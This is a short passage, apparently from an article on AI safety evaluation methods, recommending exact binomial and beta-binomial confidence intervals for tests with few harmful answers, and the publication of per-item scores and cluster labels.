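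Tests with few or no harmful answers need a different kind of interval. Kaur recommends reporting both an exact binomial limit for the actual number of prompts and a limit from a method that models similarity within families, such as the beta-binomial.

Evaluators should also publish every item's score and cluster labels where this is safe. Readers can then compute an interval for a different target, and other teams can use the results as pilot data.
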